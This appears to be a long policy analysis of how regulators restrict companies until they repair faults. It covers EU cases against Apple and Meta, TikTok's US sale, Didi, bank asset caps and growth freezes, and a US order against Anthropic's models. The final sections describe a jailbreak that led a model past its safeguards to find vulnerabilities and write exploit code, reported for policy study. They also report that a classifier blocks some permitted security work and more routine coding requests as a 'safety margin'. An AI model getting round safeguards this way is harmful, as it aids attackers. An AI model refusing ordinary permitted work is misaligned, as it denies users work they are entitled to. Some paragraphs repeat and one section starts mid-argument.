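The EU's Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", the largest platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. They must let app developers tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere and send them there to buy, a practice lawyers call steering. Apple earns a commission on purchases made inside apps, so it loses money on every purchase that moves to a developer's own website.

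In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for unlawfully restricting steering and, on the same day, fined Meta €200 million. Both companies had 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalties, according to JURIST's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta €700M for breaching Digital Markets Act* (2025). The law allows penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover. For Apple that would be more than $50 million a day, hundreds of times the daily penalty that France's CNIL set for Google.

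Apple responded in June 2025 by relaxing its limits on links to outside websites but adding new fees for purchases made through them. The *DMA Health Check* (2026) from the Coalition for App Fairness, a group of developers who have long campaigned against Apple's fees, put the combined charges at up to 20%. The group also complained about a warning screen Apple showed users who followed a link out of an app, and judged that a year after the decision Apple had failed every requirement.

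The next offer took another 14 months. On 18 August 2026 Apple (2026) announced a single set of terms for all developers in the EU, in force from 1 October. The standard rates changed as follows:

| How the user pays | Before | From 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Through Apple, in an App Store app | 30% on Apple's older terms, about 20% on its newer ones | 26% |
| Through another payment company, in an App Store app | 20% | 20% |
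| On a website, by a link from an App Store app | Up to 20% | 15% |
| In an app from outside the App Store | €0.50 for each first annual installation above a million | 5% of digital sales |

Small developers pay less under the new terms. The last row matters most to anyone who wants to compete with the App Store. Under the old fee, an app that earned money only from advertising and had two million such installations a year owed Apple €500,000, and it now owes nothing. A game with the same number of installations and €20 million in digital sales also owed €500,000 and now owes €1 million. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) reports that the head of Aptoide, a rival app store, welcomed the end of the installation fee, while Alex Moore of the campaign group Open Web Advocacy argued that the 5% commission still gives Apple a major advantage.

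Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* gives the harshest assessment. It argues that the law requires steering to be free of charge, with a few exceptions, and that a 15% fee goes well beyond them. It also objects that Apple and the Commission negotiated the settlement behind closed doors and that, without a formal decision, developers have nothing to challenge in court. That objection seems right, though a formal decision would probably have led to another lawsuit from Apple and more delay.

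Apple had little reason to hurry. It kept collecting fees throughout the 17 months, and the Commission imposed no periodic penalties, even though its decision expressly allowed them after day 60, as 9to5Mac reported. One likely reason for the lack of penalties is that the US government had threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hit American companies. Apple also hoped to escape the law for the App Store and its iPhone software until the EU's General Court dismissed its challenge to its gatekeeper status on 8 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The new terms followed six weeks later.

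*Apple's long-running app store battle with the EU* (Lovejoy, 2026) describes the dispute as apparently over. The Commission was more cautious and said it would monitor how Apple applied the terms. Apple still reviews every app before anyone can install it from outside the App Store, and its announcement did not mention the warning screen.

### Meta's second question

Meta's case concerns how the company earns its money as well as the choices it offers users. In November 2023 Meta began asking Facebook and Instagram users in the EU either to accept full tracking for advertising or to pay a monthly subscription without ads. The Digital Markets Act requires a third choice, an otherwise equivalent version that uses less personal data, and Meta must offer it without pressuring users to choose full tracking. Ads that use less data generally sell for less, so Meta has a reason to make that version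 hard to find and unattractive.

Meta changed the menu three times:

- In November 2024, after the Commission's preliminary findings, it added a free option with "less personalised" ads. It also lowered the price of the subscription, according to The Current.
- In June 2025, with the 60 days running out, it made minor changes.
- In January 2026 it introduced the version it had promised the Commission the month before.

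The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) describes this last version as the first such choice on Meta's social networks, which somewhat overstates its novelty because Meta had offered a less personalised option since 2024. The Commission also promises to collect evidence on how many people use the new option and what effect it has.

BEUC, the main European consumer organisation, tested the January version and found it better but still unlawful. *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) explains that users first choose between paying and seeing ads, and only those who choose ads then learn that they can have less personalised ones. The 2024 menu had told users they were "all set" between the two questions, so most probably never reached the second. Meta removed that screen, but the new menu probably keeps each user's earlier setting as the default,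 which for most people is full tracking. Users who switch to less personalised ads get ad breaks that interrupt their browsing, though BEUC points out that having less data about them doesn't require this.

BEUC wants Meta to face periodic penalties, as it could have wanted for Apple. It also fairly credits the threat of penalties with the changes of June 2025 and January 2026. But the question predates the law. Germany's competition authority ordered Meta in 2019 to stop combining people's data from different sources without their consent, and by late 2026 the company had still not put the free, less personalised version next to the other two.

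### TikTok's American sale

In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law giving ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, 270 days to sell the app's American business or have the app banned in the country. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or influence what they saw. ByteDance spent most of the 270 days in court, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline.

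ByteDance then missed the deadline to sell. TikTok shut down for American users on the evening of 18 January and came back the next day, after Donald Trump, who was about to take office, promised not to enforce the law for the time being. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days if a sale was well advanced. Trump instead signed five executive orders telling the Justice Department not to enforce it, which moved the date to 5 April, 19 June, 17 September, 16 December and then 23 January 2026. The sale closed on 22 January. *TikTok Deal Finalized 2026*, a lawyer's running account (Tokmakov, 2026), values the deal at $14 billion.

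ByteDance also needed Beijing's permission to hand over the system that chooses which videos people see, because China's export rules have covered recommendation algorithms since 2020. A deal was reportedly close in April 2025, but new American tariffs led China to hold it up. The two governments settled the matter as part of wider trade talks, and a deadline for ByteDance could not have made Beijing act faster.

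The new company is called TikTok USDS Joint Venture. According to TechInformed, new investors hold 50% of it, including 15% each for Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold 30.1%, and ByteDance holds 19.9%. ByteDance's stake was kept below 20% because the law treats an app as foreign-controlled if owners from an adversary country hold 20% or more.

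The law also had a second test. A sale had to end any operational relationship between the American business and ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. The joint venture passes this test only on a very loose reading:

- It licenses the algorithm from ByteDance, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), and retrains it on American users' data.
- ByteDance appoints one of the seven directors, as TechRepublic's *TikTok Strikes Deal to Offload US Operations* reported.
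- TikTok's global business keeps advertising, online shopping and marketing in the United States, so ByteDance still earns money there.

Congress left it to the president to decide whether a sale met the test, and Trump had declared in September 2025 that this one did.

The joint venture now stores Americans' data on Oracle's servers, has its code reviewed and sets its own rules on which posts to remove. But ByteDance had proposed something very similar years earlier, as Fortune (2026) noted, and the US government had rejected it as too weak. The law mainly added the change in ownership.

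People still disagree about how independent the company is of ByteDance. In July 2026 the Justice Department decided that a separate ban on TikTok on government devices no longer applied, because the app "functions independently of ByteDance" and Americans own most of it (MediaPost, *Federal Employees Can Download TikTok On Government Devices*, 2026). Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt replied that ByteDance still owns a fifth of it and that users never had to switch to a new app. The same month, a congressional aide announced that the company's security chief would testify in September to a House committee, whose members could ask about Chinese involvement (Rozen, *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House*, 2026).

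### Eighteen months without new customers

Chinese regulators took a different approach with Didi, the country's largest ride-hailing company. Didi raised $4.4 billion on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June 2021. On 2 July the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a security review and barred the company from registering new users, and on 4 July it told app stores to remove the app. People who already had the app could still book rides, so the pressure on Didi grew slowly, as it does when bank supervisors restrict a bank's growth. Meanwhile, rivals signed up the passengers and drivers Didi had to turn away.

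The regulator published neither a deadline nor a list of what Didi had to do. In May 2022 Didi's shareholders voted to leave the New York exchange, after the company told them it could not complete the review while listed there. By then its shares had lost more than 80% of their value. In July the regulator fined Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for illegally collecting personal data, including nearly 12 million screenshots from passengers' phones. New registrations resumed on 16 January 2023.

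Didi said it had corrected the problems the review found, and the regulator accepted this, but neither published an account of the corrections. Didi may have deleted data, rebuilt its systems or done little. The only structural change outsiders could confirm was the delisting, which the regulator had never publicly ordered.

### When the threat of closure works

TikTok gave up its rewards scheme in two days because the Commission could stop it anyway and the scheme was worth little. ByteDance faced a far larger threat but still didn't sell on time. A sale meant giving up a large part of a very profitable business and required Beijing's permission, so ByteDance preferred to shut down the service. The shutdown lasted less than a day, and the company learned that the government didn't want to be blamed for a longer one. Each postponement after that made the next one easier to expect. Ayres and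 Braithwaite described this problem with extensions, which give a company a reason to wait if it can win more time.

The threat still had some effect. In August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to sell within 90 days, but no sale followed. The Supreme Court had upheld the 2024 law, which allowed penalties of $5,000 per user against app stores and hosting companies, so ByteDance couldn't count on every future president to ignore it. That probably explains why ByteDance sold at all, 21 months after the law and on terms close to its own earlier proposal.

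The restriction on Didi was already in force, so the company had a strong incentive to finish quickly. But a freeze puts pressure only on the company. The regulator decided when the review was complete, lost nothing by taking its time, and had published no conditions that Didi could show it had met.

The Commission's realistic threat against Apple and Meta was financial penalties, and it never collected the periodic ones. Nobody threatened to close Apple's App Store or Facebook in Europe, and under the Digital Markets Act the Commission can consider breaking up a company only after repeated breaches, normally at least three decisions in eight years. Apple and Meta each made an offer around the 60-day mark, which gave the Commission something new to assess while the old business carried on. A partial offer is therefore useful to a company even if the company expects the regulator to ask for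 more.

Regulators get quicker results when they ask a company to return to something it has already run. TikTok only had to go back to the app it had before the rewards. The Commission made a similar demand in 2026, after Meta barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp and then offered to readmit them for a fee. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier terms, including free service messages, for up to three years while it investigates. Because those terms already existed, Meta had no new system to design and no plan to negotiate.

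## How do bank supervisors pair a freeze with a long repair?

A bank with weak risk controls usually has no better earlier controls to restore, so its supervisor has to wait while it builds new ones. Supervisors often restrict the bank's growth, sometimes for years, until they have tested the repair. This practice makes finance the strongest precedent for demanding deep change from an AI company.

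Bank supervisors also start with more power than data protection authorities. A bank can't operate without a licence, so it can't avoid its supervisor. Examiners monitor large American banks all year, read their internal documents and write to their boards about what they find. Most of this stays confidential, so an examiner can describe a serious weakness without frightening depositors.

Confidential pressure alone did not work at Wells Fargo, where staff had opened millions of accounts that customers never asked for. The Federal Reserve wrote non-public letters from 2013 to 2017 urging the bank to repair its risk management. The OCC told it to set up a company-wide programme against unfair and deceptive practices, but the bank had not done so more than four years later. These details come from the House Financial Services Committee's *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic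 majority's staff that the full committee did not adopt.

### Sixty days for a plan

The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's assets, imposed on 2 February 2018, stood at about $1.95 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018). Every director had to sign the order, and the Federal Reserve announced at the same time that the bank would replace four of them within the year. Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve’s Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* (2018), a law firm's memo, sets out how the bank could get free:

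1. Within 60 days, the bank submits written plans for stronger board oversight and better risk management.
2. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco approves the plans, and the bank puts them into effect.
3. Outside experts acceptable to the Reserve Bank review the improvements, by 30 September 2018.
4. If the review satisfies the Federal Reserve, it lifts the cap.
5. Once the changes have become ordinary practice, outside experts carry out a second review.

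Wells Fargo filed its plans on 3 April 2018, on day 60. On 7 May the Federal Reserve rejected them because they were too incomplete for its staff to assess. It gave the bank 90 days to try again, then granted two extensions. The bank filed new plans on 31 October, and the Federal Reserve rejected those too, on 11 March 2019. Throughout this period, Federal Reserve staff met the bank every week and commented on drafts, so the bank probably had a good idea of what they wanted.

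The Federal Reserve reportedly accepted a plan in early 2021, and the bank reportedly submitted the first outside review in 2024. The bank met its 60-day deadline, but it took about three years to produce an acceptable plan and another four years to carry it out and prove it had done so before the cap ended in 2025.

The House Financial Services Committee's *Republican Staff Report* found that the bank was no closer to complying with its regulators' orders in March 2019 than in 2016. The committee staff had political reasons to be harsh, but others reached similar conclusions. The OCC (2020) said it was unacceptable that the earlier management had not promptly corrected its faults.

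### How the cap distorted the repair

Wells Fargo itself asked for the date of 30 September 2018 while negotiating the order. Its board then wanted every change in place by 31 July to leave time for the review. Federal Reserve staff doubted that this was reasonable and said the dates were flexible. The bank's internal auditors warned that the schedule left too little time to check whether the changes worked. After the first rejection, Ted Craver, a director, wondered in an email whether the bank had "rushed the job in our zeal to clear this hurdle quickly".

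Tim Sloan, the chief executive, treated the cap as the main problem. In June 2018 he asked the Federal Reserve for more time "to develop a robust response". Two days earlier he had told senior directors that his team could resubmit on time, but that a delay would make approval more likely and make the bank look less fixated on the cap. The bank first told investors to expect the cap to last into the first part of 2019, and later until the end of that year. In April 2019, after Sloan had left, it stopped giving dates. That month its new chief risk officer, Amanda Norton, warned colleagues of reports that staff were cutting corners on a key part of the work because they lacked time and resources.

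The cap does not seem to have done harm. The confidential letters had achieved even less, and the OCC observed in March 2019 that most of the bank's progress seemed to follow repeated pressure from regulators. The cap gave the bank a strong reason to finish the repairs, but also a reason to make them look finished when they weren't. The bank couldn't get away with this because the Federal Reserve could refuse a weak plan and the cap would stay in place without further action. A regulator that uses a fixed-term suspension has to find grounds for renewing it each time.

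The Federal Reserve also relaxed the cap during the pandemic. It let the bank exclude loans made under an emergency programme for businesses, on condition that the bank passed agreed amounts from those loans to the Treasury or to non-profit groups. Small firms got their loans, and the bank had no easy way to profit from the exception.

### How good was the repair?

The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap after examining the bank's work, reading the outside assessments and making its own. It ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after the second outside review and what the Federal Reserve (2026) described as nearly a decade of remediation. The bank then had no outstanding public consent orders for the first time in at least 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026). However, an OCC action over its money-laundering controls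 remained open, according to CeFPro's *Fed lifts Wells Fargo enforcement order after decade of reforms* (2026).

Outsiders have little evidence beyond the Federal Reserve's own statements. American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* reported that the Fed agreed to publish some information from an outside review only after pressure from Senator Elizabeth Warren. David Zaring, who studies financial regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, called the Fed's handling of the cap "problematically untransparent". When the cap ended, Warren and Representative Maxine Waters objected in a letter published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats. The letter listed penalties the bank had received while the cap was in place and asked for five years of examination reports. Those penalties don't prove that the bank's risk controls were still inadequate, because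 a very large bank will break some rules even with good controls. The examination reports might show whether the controls were adequate, but they are confidential.

### Six months without new features in Singapore

The digital services of DBS, Singapore's largest bank, kept failing, sometimes for eight to 12 hours. After a two-day outage in November 2021, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) made DBS hold more capital against operational risk, the risk of losses from failures in a bank's systems and processes. In May 2023, after two more outages, MAS raised the multiplier on the bank's operational risk from 1.5 to 1.8, according to The Star's *Singapore's central bank imposes additional capital requirement of RM5.35bil on DBS Bank* (2023). Three more disruptions followed in September and October.

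On 1 November 2023 MAS barred DBS for six months from taking on new business ventures, making non-essential changes to its IT systems, or reducing its network of branches and cash machines. MustShareNews reported exceptions for changes needed for security, regulatory compliance and risk management. The restrictions are sensible because software updates often cause outages, engineers who aren't building new features can work on repairs, and customers need branches and cash machines when the app is down.

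DBS already knew a good deal about its faults. A special board committee had appointed two independent technology experts and hired the consultancy Accenture, which finished reviewing the bank's digital services in August, according to DBS. Business Today's *S’pore Regulator Bars DBS For 6 Months From New Business Acquisitions* (2023) reports that DBS still needed up to 24 months for the structural changes, and that MAS warned outages might happen in the meantime.

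MAS let the six-month pause on DBS end on schedule, although the repair was unfinished and the bank was still simplifying the architecture of its systems. MAS credited DBS with better technology governance, system resilience, and handling of changes and incidents (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Will Not Extend Six-Month Pause On DBS Bank’s*, 2024). DBS (2024) promised that resuming new ventures would not distract it from the repair.

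Two days later, on 2 May, its online banking failed again. Services were back about two hours after the bank first put up warnings (Tan, 2024, *MAS to ensure DBS identifies root cause of recent disruptions*). That was much faster than in 2023, which fits the improvements DBS had made by then to its incident management, since these shorten outages without preventing them. DBS had two more outages in the first half of 2025 and another on 19 March 2026 (Fintech News Singapore, 2026). On 23 July its payment app PayLah! went down for about four and a half hours (Fintech News Singapore, 2026). After the March outage, Alex Yeo, a member of parliament, asked whether its cause resembled those of the earlier outages (Caproasia, 2026, *Written reply to Parliamentary Question on findings about DBS and POSB*).

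MAS kept the higher capital requirement and will lift it only when DBS has shown that it can keep its services running and handle disruptions well. The requirement still appeared in DBS's accounts for the end of 2025, more than two and a half years after MAS raised it. It makes sense to use a short, painful freeze to redirect the engineers and a milder measure for the rest of the repair. But the capital requirement is very mild. It came to about S$1.6 billion in 2023, and at the end of 2025 the group held some S$28 billion more core capital than its minimum.

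### Freezes in India and Germany

Supervisors in India and Germany restricted the business that was straining a bank's systems or controls and let existing customers continue as before. Wells Fargo and DBS are included for comparison.

| Bank | What the supervisor froze | Length | Condition for release | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Total assets | 7 years 4 months | Accepted plans in effect, and an outside review | Whole order ended in March 2026 |
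| DBS | Non-essential IT changes, new ventures, branch cuts | 6 months | Fixed term, which MAS could extend | Outage after two days, others in 2025 and 2026 |
| HDFC Bank | New digital launches and new credit card customers | 8 months for cards, 15 for launches | The regulator's satisfaction with the repair | Both resumed |
| Kotak Mahindra Bank | Online sign-up and new credit cards | Under 10 months | An outside audit, and repair of every fault found | Both resumed |
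| N26 | New customers above 50,000 a month | About 2½ years | Better controls on money laundering | New restrictions for other faults in December 2025 |

In December 2020, after two years of outages at HDFC Bank, the Reserve Bank of India stopped it from issuing new credit cards and launching digital products. The latest outage had come that November, when a power failure hit the bank's main data centre. The regulator then appointed an outside firm to audit the bank's IT systems. HDFC Bank had been the country's largest card issuer, and its number of cards in use shrank while its rivals kept adding theirs. The Reserve Bank lifted the restriction on cards in August 2021 and the one on digital launches in March 2022. A partial release like this rewards the company before the repair is finished, and lets the regulator see how the repair holds up before lifting the remaining restrictions.

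The Reserve Bank of India stopped Kotak Mahindra from signing up new customers online in April 2024, after two years of IT examinations. The examiners had found serious weaknesses in areas such as software patching, user access and disaster recovery, and judged the bank's reported fixes inadequate, incorrect or short-lived. The bank needed the Reserve Bank's approval before an outside audit could begin. The Reserve Bank lifted the restriction in February 2025, so the bank satisfied its examiners in under ten months after failing to do so for two years. The earlier examinations had done much of the groundwork, and a regulator with no previous contact with a company should not expect a freeze to bring repairs as quickly.

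N26, an online bank in Berlin, had grown faster than its money-laundering checks. BaFin, the German financial regulator, appointed a special monitor and in November 2021 limited the bank to 50,000 new customers a month, when it had reportedly been adding about 170,000. BaFin raised the limit to 60,000 and removed it in June 2024. In December 2025 it stepped in again over weaknesses in risk management and complaint handling. It appointed a new monitor, required more capital and stopped N26 from making new mortgage loans in the Netherlands. N26 had repaired the fault BaFin named in 2021, but evidently it was still not well run in general.

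### Living wills

Supervisors can get a lot done in under six months when they say precisely what is wrong. American law requires the largest banks to write "living wills", plans for winding themselves up in bankruptcy without a public rescue. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. They sent each bank a list of its deficiencies and gave it until 1 October to fix them.

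Four of the five banks passed. In December the agencies found that Wells Fargo had corrected one of its three deficiencies. It had not done enough to simplify its legal structure or to make sure that services shared between its legal entities would continue in a bankruptcy. The agencies barred it from setting up new international bank entities and from buying non-bank companies, and threatened to cap the size of its non-bank business if it had not fixed the other two deficiencies by the end of March 2017. Wells Fargo submitted a revised plan, and the agencies lifted the restrictions in April.

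The same bank repaired its living will in about a year, but its risk management took seven. A living will is mostly a document, though a convincing one requires changes to how a bank is organised. The agencies had already listed the gaps in the bank's plan and could compare it with similar banks' plans. The 2018 order required effective management of all the bank's risks, across hundreds of thousands of employees, and a bank can show that it has achieved this only through a long period of normal operation.

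The threatened penalties also escalated in steps. If a bank still fell short, the agencies could impose stricter capital rules or limits on growth, and after two more years they could force it to sell parts of its business. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, and the agencies never had to go beyond its lower half.

### Citigroup and Starling

Citigroup is an example of a long repair without a freeze. In October 2020 the OCC and the Federal Reserve ordered it to repair its risk management, data and internal controls, and the OCC fined it $400 million, but they did not cap its assets. In July 2024 they fined it another $136 million, about five days of its 2023 profit, for making too little progress, especially on data quality. The OCC also required it to show every quarter that it was devoting enough resources to the work.

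The two cases don't show that a cap would have worked faster at Citigroup, since Wells Fargo had one and, after four years, had only recently got a plan approved. But a cap is better at keeping the cost of delay visible. Wells Fargo paid for every extra quarter automatically, while Citigroup's regulators had to establish that the bank was falling behind and then impose a penalty.

In September 2021 Starling, a British online bank, agreed with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of its regulators, to freeze the opening of accounts for new high-risk customers until it had improved its controls against financial crime. Starling broke the agreement, and by November 2023 it had opened more than 54,000 accounts for about 49,000 such customers. The FCA fined it £29 million in October 2024.

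To obey its restriction, Starling had to recognise high-risk customers, which was the kind of check it was weak at. Wells Fargo's cap applied to a single total in accounts the bank already had to publish, so anyone could see whether the bank had exceeded it. An order to stop serving "dangerous" users or to refuse "harmful" requests would have the same problem as Starling's restriction, because the company would first have to detect those users or requests. A limit on the total number of new customers is cruder, but a regulator can check it.

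### What AI regulators would need

Bank examiners know a firm before they restrict it. They had found Kotak Mahindra's faults over two years, and Federal Reserve staff could tell Wells Fargo's directors within weeks what a plan lacked. No government yet has a standing right to keep examiners inside a frontier AI developer, apart from whatever it can order after an incident, so regulators would spend much of a short pause learning how the system works. Banks aren't always open with examiners either. In 2017, the OCC uncovered a Wells Fargo policy that allowed the bank to misuse legal privilege to withhold information from regulators and its own board. The bank also withheld documents, including board minutes, from the outside consultant reviewing its sales practices.

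In June 2026 the European Central Bank said it would scrap about 40 of the roughly 130 reports it requires from banks and soften its expectations for bank governance, as part of a wider retreat from measures introduced after the global financial crisis, according to The Business Times' *ECB cuts banks' reporting duties, softens governance expectations* (2026). An AI regulator that wants to copy banking should copy supervisors' access to banks, which matters more than the number of reports.

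A growth restriction can last because customers can tolerate it. Wells Fargo went on taking deposits and lending, so nobody pressed the Federal Reserve to restore a service, whereas TikTok's American shutdown lasted less than a day. An AI regulator could let a developer keep serving its existing customers but stop it from adding new ones or releasing a more capable model. This suits weak internal controls and faults that become more dangerous with scale, but not a model that gives dangerous help, because existing users would keep getting that help until the repair was finished.

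Decades of examinations have also given banking a reasonably settled idea of what a finished repair looks like, and banks can draw on many outside reviewers. Even so, Wells Fargo and its supervisor disagreed for years about what counted as a complete plan. For frontier models, regulators and developers haven't agreed how often a safeguard may fail, and few outsiders have the access and skill to test safeguards. Without an agreed standard, the company can't prove that it has finished the repair, and the regulator can't easily justify either keeping the restriction or lifting it.

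Holding directors responsible is easier to copy. The Federal Reserve made Wells Fargo's directors sign the order and publicly reprimanded the former chairman and a former lead director. An AI regulator could ask a developer's board to sign an order within a day, if the law let it issue one.

The long repair period is the hardest part of this approach to apply to AI companies. A bank's risk management system will still be in use after seven years, but an AI developer may replace its leading model several times in one year, so an order to repair a particular model would soon apply to a product that nobody uses. A long restriction on an AI company would have to cover how it tests, approves and monitors all its models, which is closer to what the Federal Reserve asked of Wells Fargo than to what Italy asked of OpenAI.

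One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Both legal grounds were a stretch. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its source code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), as controlled technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the technology and code stay where they are. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought it lacked that power. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners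 from every country.

Export law was also a poor fit for the problem because a weak safeguard helps American criminals as much as foreign ones. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' citizenship, it could lawfully have kept serving Americans without fixing the safeguard.

One customer, an American company with staff in Canada called Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and described its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the suit lost most of its practical purpose before a court could test that argument.

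Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to stop the technique. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, the user gets a notice and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The figure covers one known technique, so it does not measure how well Fable 5 resists jailbreaks in general. An attacker who knows that a method no longer works will look for another. Anthropic also did not publish how many attempts it had tested or how much it had varied them.

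The repair made things worse for ordinary programmers. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which the classifiers are supposed to leave alone. It did not say how much more often.

Anthropic could act this quickly because a classifier runs alongside a model, so the model itself doesn't have to change. It had also doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch, so it started with a large team that knew the system. The order still seems to have made a difference. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that when his safety organisation, FAR.AI, reports a weakness, developers normally listen but dispute how serious it is, set their own timetable and don't promise to act. Anthropic also disputed the seriousness here, but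 it had a repair in place within 18 days.

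## What changed while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline?

Supervisors restricted the banks for months or years, and customers kept their accounts throughout. On 12 June 2026, the US government gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to obey an order restricting access to its two newest models, and every customer lost access to them. The government had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to one of its models, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. During the 18 days the controls lasted, Anthropic trained one new safeguard and gave the government a list of promises, several of which covered work it was already doing.

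### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same model, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had safeguards to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

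Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. It led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. S&P Global (2026) reported that an official later declined to confirm or deny this.

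At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, as News Times (2026) reported from a copy that Bloomberg had seen. The 90-minute figure comes from *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic faced criminal penalties and could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everybody. The British bank Starling had a similar difficulty when it had to recognise high-risk customers before it could turn them away, but it went on opening accounts.

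Anthropic co-founder and chief compute officer Tom Brown then held talks with Lutnick and other senior officials, while chief executive Dario Amodei kept out of the way to reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had good reason to hurry, since it had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier and its latest valuation was above $900 billion.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

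### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

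Both were a stretch, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its source code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training), as controlled technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the technology and code stay where they are. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The rule on military intelligence also names particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners from every country.

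Export law was also a poor fit for the problem because a weak safeguard is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, it could lawfully have kept serving Americans without repairing anything.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, filed suit on 23 June and described its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the suit lost most of its practical purpose.

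### How serious was the fault?

Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The rule he cited suggests that he feared foreign spies would use the models for hacking, and Mayer Brown thought this fear had a factual basis, given the models' reported abilities. Anthropic's design also supports the government's position, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model and only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's abilities. A way to bypass those safeguards therefore deserves attention even if its first results are minor.

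Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had given nobody anything new. When it tried the same tasks on weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including its own small and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, Chinese intelligence could have got the same help with these tasks from a Chinese model despite the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow gaps, so recalling a model for one would halt nearly all new releases.

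More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Katie Moussouris, who has advised on an international agreement controlling exports of arms and dual-use technology, told CyberScoop that restricting all foreign sales of Fable 5 was "heavy handed".

Anthropic's account has held up better than the government's. Commerce has published no evidence against it. The department also let Fable 5 return after a repair aimed at a single technique, which would be strange if officials thought the public could reach Mythos's full abilities. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and reproducing the results in one report doesn't prove that the same method could never have produced worse ones.

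### A new classifier

The main repair was a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model and its answers. Fable 5 already had several. Anthropic wants them to block clearly harmful work, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work, such as developing exploits, although professional security testers do the latter every day. Anthropic doesn't object to the model finding flaws that other tools can already find, but it deliberately blocks many of these requests too, as a "safety margin" to make it less likely that something dangerous gets through. The classifiers should allow debugging and routine patching.

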